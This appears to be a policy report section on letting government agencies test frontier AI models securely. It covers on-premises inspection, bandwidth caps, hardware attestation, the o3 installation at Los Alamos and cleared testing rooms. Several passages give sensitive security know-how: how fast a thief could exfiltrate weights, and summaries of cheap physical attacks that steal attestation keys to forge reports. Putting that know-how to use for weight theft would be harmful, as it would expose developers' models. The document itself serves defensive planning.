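Governments have examined companies' secrets on company premises before. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened a centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 so that specialists could look for hidden or accidental weaknesses in equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who held high-level British security clearances. Britain was mainly worried about its supplier rather than theft, but the centre shows that cleared specialists can study source code in depth without the government taking custody of it.

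The centre's oversight board, led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in 2019 that Huawei's software engineering had serious and systematic defects. The centre's specialists had also struggled for years to confirm that the source code they read was the code running in British networks, because compiling it did not reliably reproduce the installed program. Testers of AI models can face a similar problem if a developer shows them one version and releases another.

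In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised the centre for letting Huawei police itself, and the government set up the oversight board the following year. That criticism would apply less to an AI test in which officials wrote the questions and graded the answers, even if the developer's employees ran the machines.

Microsoft has let governments inspect the source code of Windows and other products since 2003. From 2014 it opened centres in countries including the United States, Belgium, Singapore and China, where officials can study the code but can't take it away. The best-known losses of Microsoft's code happened outside these centres. In 2004 parts of the Windows 2000 source code appeared online, apparently from Mainsoft, a partner that had its own copy. In 2020 the hackers behind the SolarWinds attack, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, viewed some of Microsoft's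 code through an internal account.

This modestly supports inspection on the owner's premises. Inspection rooms should protect weights even better than they protect source code, because an official can remember a clever piece of code but can't memorise a trillion numbers.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also put physical speed limits, like those in the SL5 draft, on the links out of the testing area. A 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a one-terabyte file in 800 seconds.

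| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | About 3 years |

A thief could halve these times by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, with some loss of quality. Evaluators sending out text would hardly notice the slowest limit, 10 kilobytes a second, because it allows 864 megabytes a day, far more than a small team could write.

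A thief could also take more during a longer visit. At 10 kilobytes a second, he could take about 26 gigabytes, or 2.6% of the file, in a 30-day test. In four months, the length of Apollo's stay at OpenAI, he could take about 10%, and over a permanent team's link he could in theory take the whole model in a little over three years. A developer should therefore also cap the total data sent out. A cap of one gigabyte per assessment, for example, would limit a thief to a thousandth of the file.

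A developer can't apply such tight limits on outgoing data to the machines that serve customers. A model that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out about two terabytes, at two bytes a token, so a thief might hide the weights in ordinary traffic. The evaluators need separate machines, with a limit that an intruder can't switch off from inside the network. Network limits don't stop someone from copying the weights to a portable drive, so the developer also has to block the ports and check what people carry out.

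### Hardware that proves what it is running

Confidential computing shuts out even a machine's operator by keeping a program's data encrypted in memory, so a developer and an agency could run a test together without either seeing the other's secrets. But before sending anything, each side has to know that the distant machine really is protected and is running the right program. The chip can provide that evidence through attestation, a signed statement of what it is running. The details vary between manufacturers, but the process goes roughly like this:

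1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with the public key, but only the secret key can produce them.
2. When the protected program starts, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The developer sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
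4. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the random number and a new public encryption key, whose secret half never leaves the protected area.
5. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with that of the program both sides inspected beforehand.
6. If everything matches, the developer uses the new key to send the encrypted weights. The agency makes the same checks and sends its questions.

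The program then puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as a score. If it also computes a hash of the weights, the agency can check later whether the developer released the same model. A check like this would have solved a problem for the inspectors of Huawei's code, who struggled to confirm that the code they reviewed was the code Huawei deployed.

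So far researchers have tried this only on a small scale. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a proof of concept with Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial seems to have used a small public model and harmless questions in place of real secrets. In 2025 researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1, so the test put nothing valuable at risk.

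The method suits a fixed list of questions better than open-ended investigation. Researchers who examine a model's internals may rewrite their programs several times a day, and the developer would have to approve each new version before its hash could pass the check. In a hacking test, the model exchanges commands with a simulated network, which would have to either fit inside the protected area or communicate with it over a link that could leak data. Computing speed is less of an obstacle, since published measurements on Nvidia's AI chips have mostly found slowdowns of less than 10%.

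Cheap physical attacks are a more serious problem. In the autumn of 2025 researchers published three of them.

- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and British universities, used a circuit board costing about $50. The researchers placed it between a server's processor and its memory, where it passed the start-up checks and then let them get at protected data on Intel and AMD machines.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory, and recovered the key that the machine used for attestation.
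- TEE.fail, from a team at the same two universities, did something similar on newer servers with a faster type of memory. The stolen keys also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them.

The last two attacks exploited a shortcut that makes encryption faster. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer could recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets from them. Intel and AMD do not claim that their protections withstand this kind of physical attack.

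Someone in an agency's server room could read the weights during a test. They could do more damage with a stolen attestation key, which would let them sign a false report that an ordinary computer was protected. A developer that trusted the report would send its weights to a machine the thief could read. To prevent this, the developer could accept reports only from particular chips whose location it has verified, and have its own staff guard those chips.

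Attestation is still useful against hackers who attack over the network, as most of those in the earlier breaches did, but much less so against whoever controls the building where the machines are kept. A developer hosting the machines could read the agency's questions by attacking its own hardware, and an agency hosting them could take the weights, so the two sides have to decide which loss would be worse.

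Some companies will accept the risk to their weights if the customer is valuable enough. In 2025 Google announced that customers, including governments, could run its Gemini models on servers in their own buildings, even without an internet connection. Google relies partly on Nvidia's protected chips to keep those customers from copying the models.

### The o3 transfer to Los Alamos

The clearest public example of a frontier model moving into a government facility involves Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the Energy Department. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. The move had nothing to do with a test or a legal demand. Scientists from the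 country's three nuclear weapons laboratories would share the model. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review" of how they used it, and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was running o3. The laboratory planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Its director, Thom Mason, said this was the first time OpenAI's reasoning models had served national security purposes on a government machine of this kind.

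Neither announcement explained how the weights reached the laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, based on a visit there, reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May with armed guards, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Limits on outgoing data don't protect weights carried on a drive, so the guards made sense. But they protected the weights only on the journey, and after that OpenAI had to rely on the laboratory.

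Accounts differ on when the machine joined the classified network. Vox puts the move in August, after several months of general scientific work, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), from early May, describes the move as under way. If Vox is right, the weights spent up to three months on the machine before it joined that network, though Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as closed off from the wider internet.

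OpenAI took a smaller risk than a developer would take with an unreleased model. Customers had been able to use o3 since April, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, in August, three weeks before the laboratory's announcement. A stolen copy would have lost much of its value within months. The agency's copy also becomes outdated, because a classified network can't download updates, so the agency needs another delivery to stay current.

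Getting a copy back is also hard. The American government generally treats a drive that has been connected to a classified system as classified, so a developer can't just collect it when the work ends. Only people with the right clearances could check that the agency had erased it. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory said in its announcement what would happen to the o3 weights afterwards.

Vox reports that moving Venado to the secure network also cut off a number of research projects at the laboratory, which was one of the main reasons for buying two more supercomputers. Venado had 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors, far more than a test would need. But even a single server able to hold a one-terabyte model costs several hundred thousand dollars, a large expense for the civilian testing centre.

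### Secret questions in the developer's logs

Agencies have a reason to hold their own copies of models for classified tests, because they want to keep secret questions out of a developer's logs. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an expert might ask about a design problem that few people know exists. A foreign spy who read the question would learn what the problem is. A long series of questions could also show which routes to a weapon worry the government most, or where its knowledge has gaps.

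Most of the developer's employees have no security clearance, and a foreign intelligence service might also get into the logs. The agency objects to this for the same reason the developer objects to government copies. Each would be giving its secrets to another holder whose defences it can't control.

The model's answers may also be classified. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a model on a developer's ordinary servers gave a correct and detailed answer about weapon design, the developer could end up storing nuclear secrets that its own engineers weren't allowed to read.

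An agency can avoid these problems by running the model on a network it already trusts with classified information, which is why officials keep asking for copies of models they don't want to own. But this reason applies only to tests with classified questions, and S. 2938 would also let the energy secretary demand weights for unclassified tests.

### Other ways to run a classified test

An agency can sometimes design a test that doesn't require sharing secrets. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads, to find out whether its Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. The agency couldn't give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and Anthropic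 used it to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. On about 300 artificial prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

This worked for a filter, which only has to recognise a worrying subject. It would help less in measuring whether a model can solve a secret design problem, because a question vague enough to share may no longer test the relevant skill.

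A developer could instead keep the model and get security clearances for some of its staff. They would run the test in a secure room on the developer's premises, on machines with no outside connection, and officials would bring in their questions and take the results away. The weights would stay with the developer, and only cleared people would see the questions. OpenAI already has cleared researchers, so the idea is practical. But the government would have to approve the room, and only US citizens can get full clearances, which would rule out many of the engineers who know the model best. A small developer might wait many months for its first clearances. A law could start that process when a developer begins training a large model, so that the room would be ready in time for testing.

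A jointly controlled site is harder to run but gives each side more protection. Britain and the United States shared control of Thor nuclear missiles between 1959 and 1963, and a launch needed one key held by a British officer and another held by an American. For an AI model, the developer could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key in two, so that neither half reveals anything without the other. The split protects the stored file, but the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so both sides would need a guard in the room throughout the test and would have to agree on every cable and device. That would make sense for a few permanent sites testing several developers' models, but hardly for a single 30-day review. Such a site would also hold several developers' weights in one building, so the operators should erase each model before the next one arrives.

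The cleared room looks like the best choice before a model is released, when a stolen copy would be worth most and few organisations hold the weights. It suits an agency that only wants to test, but it wouldn't satisfy the NSA, which also wants frontier models for its own work. The NSA could run its tests in the developer's room and negotiate for a copy after release, as Los Alamos did with o3.
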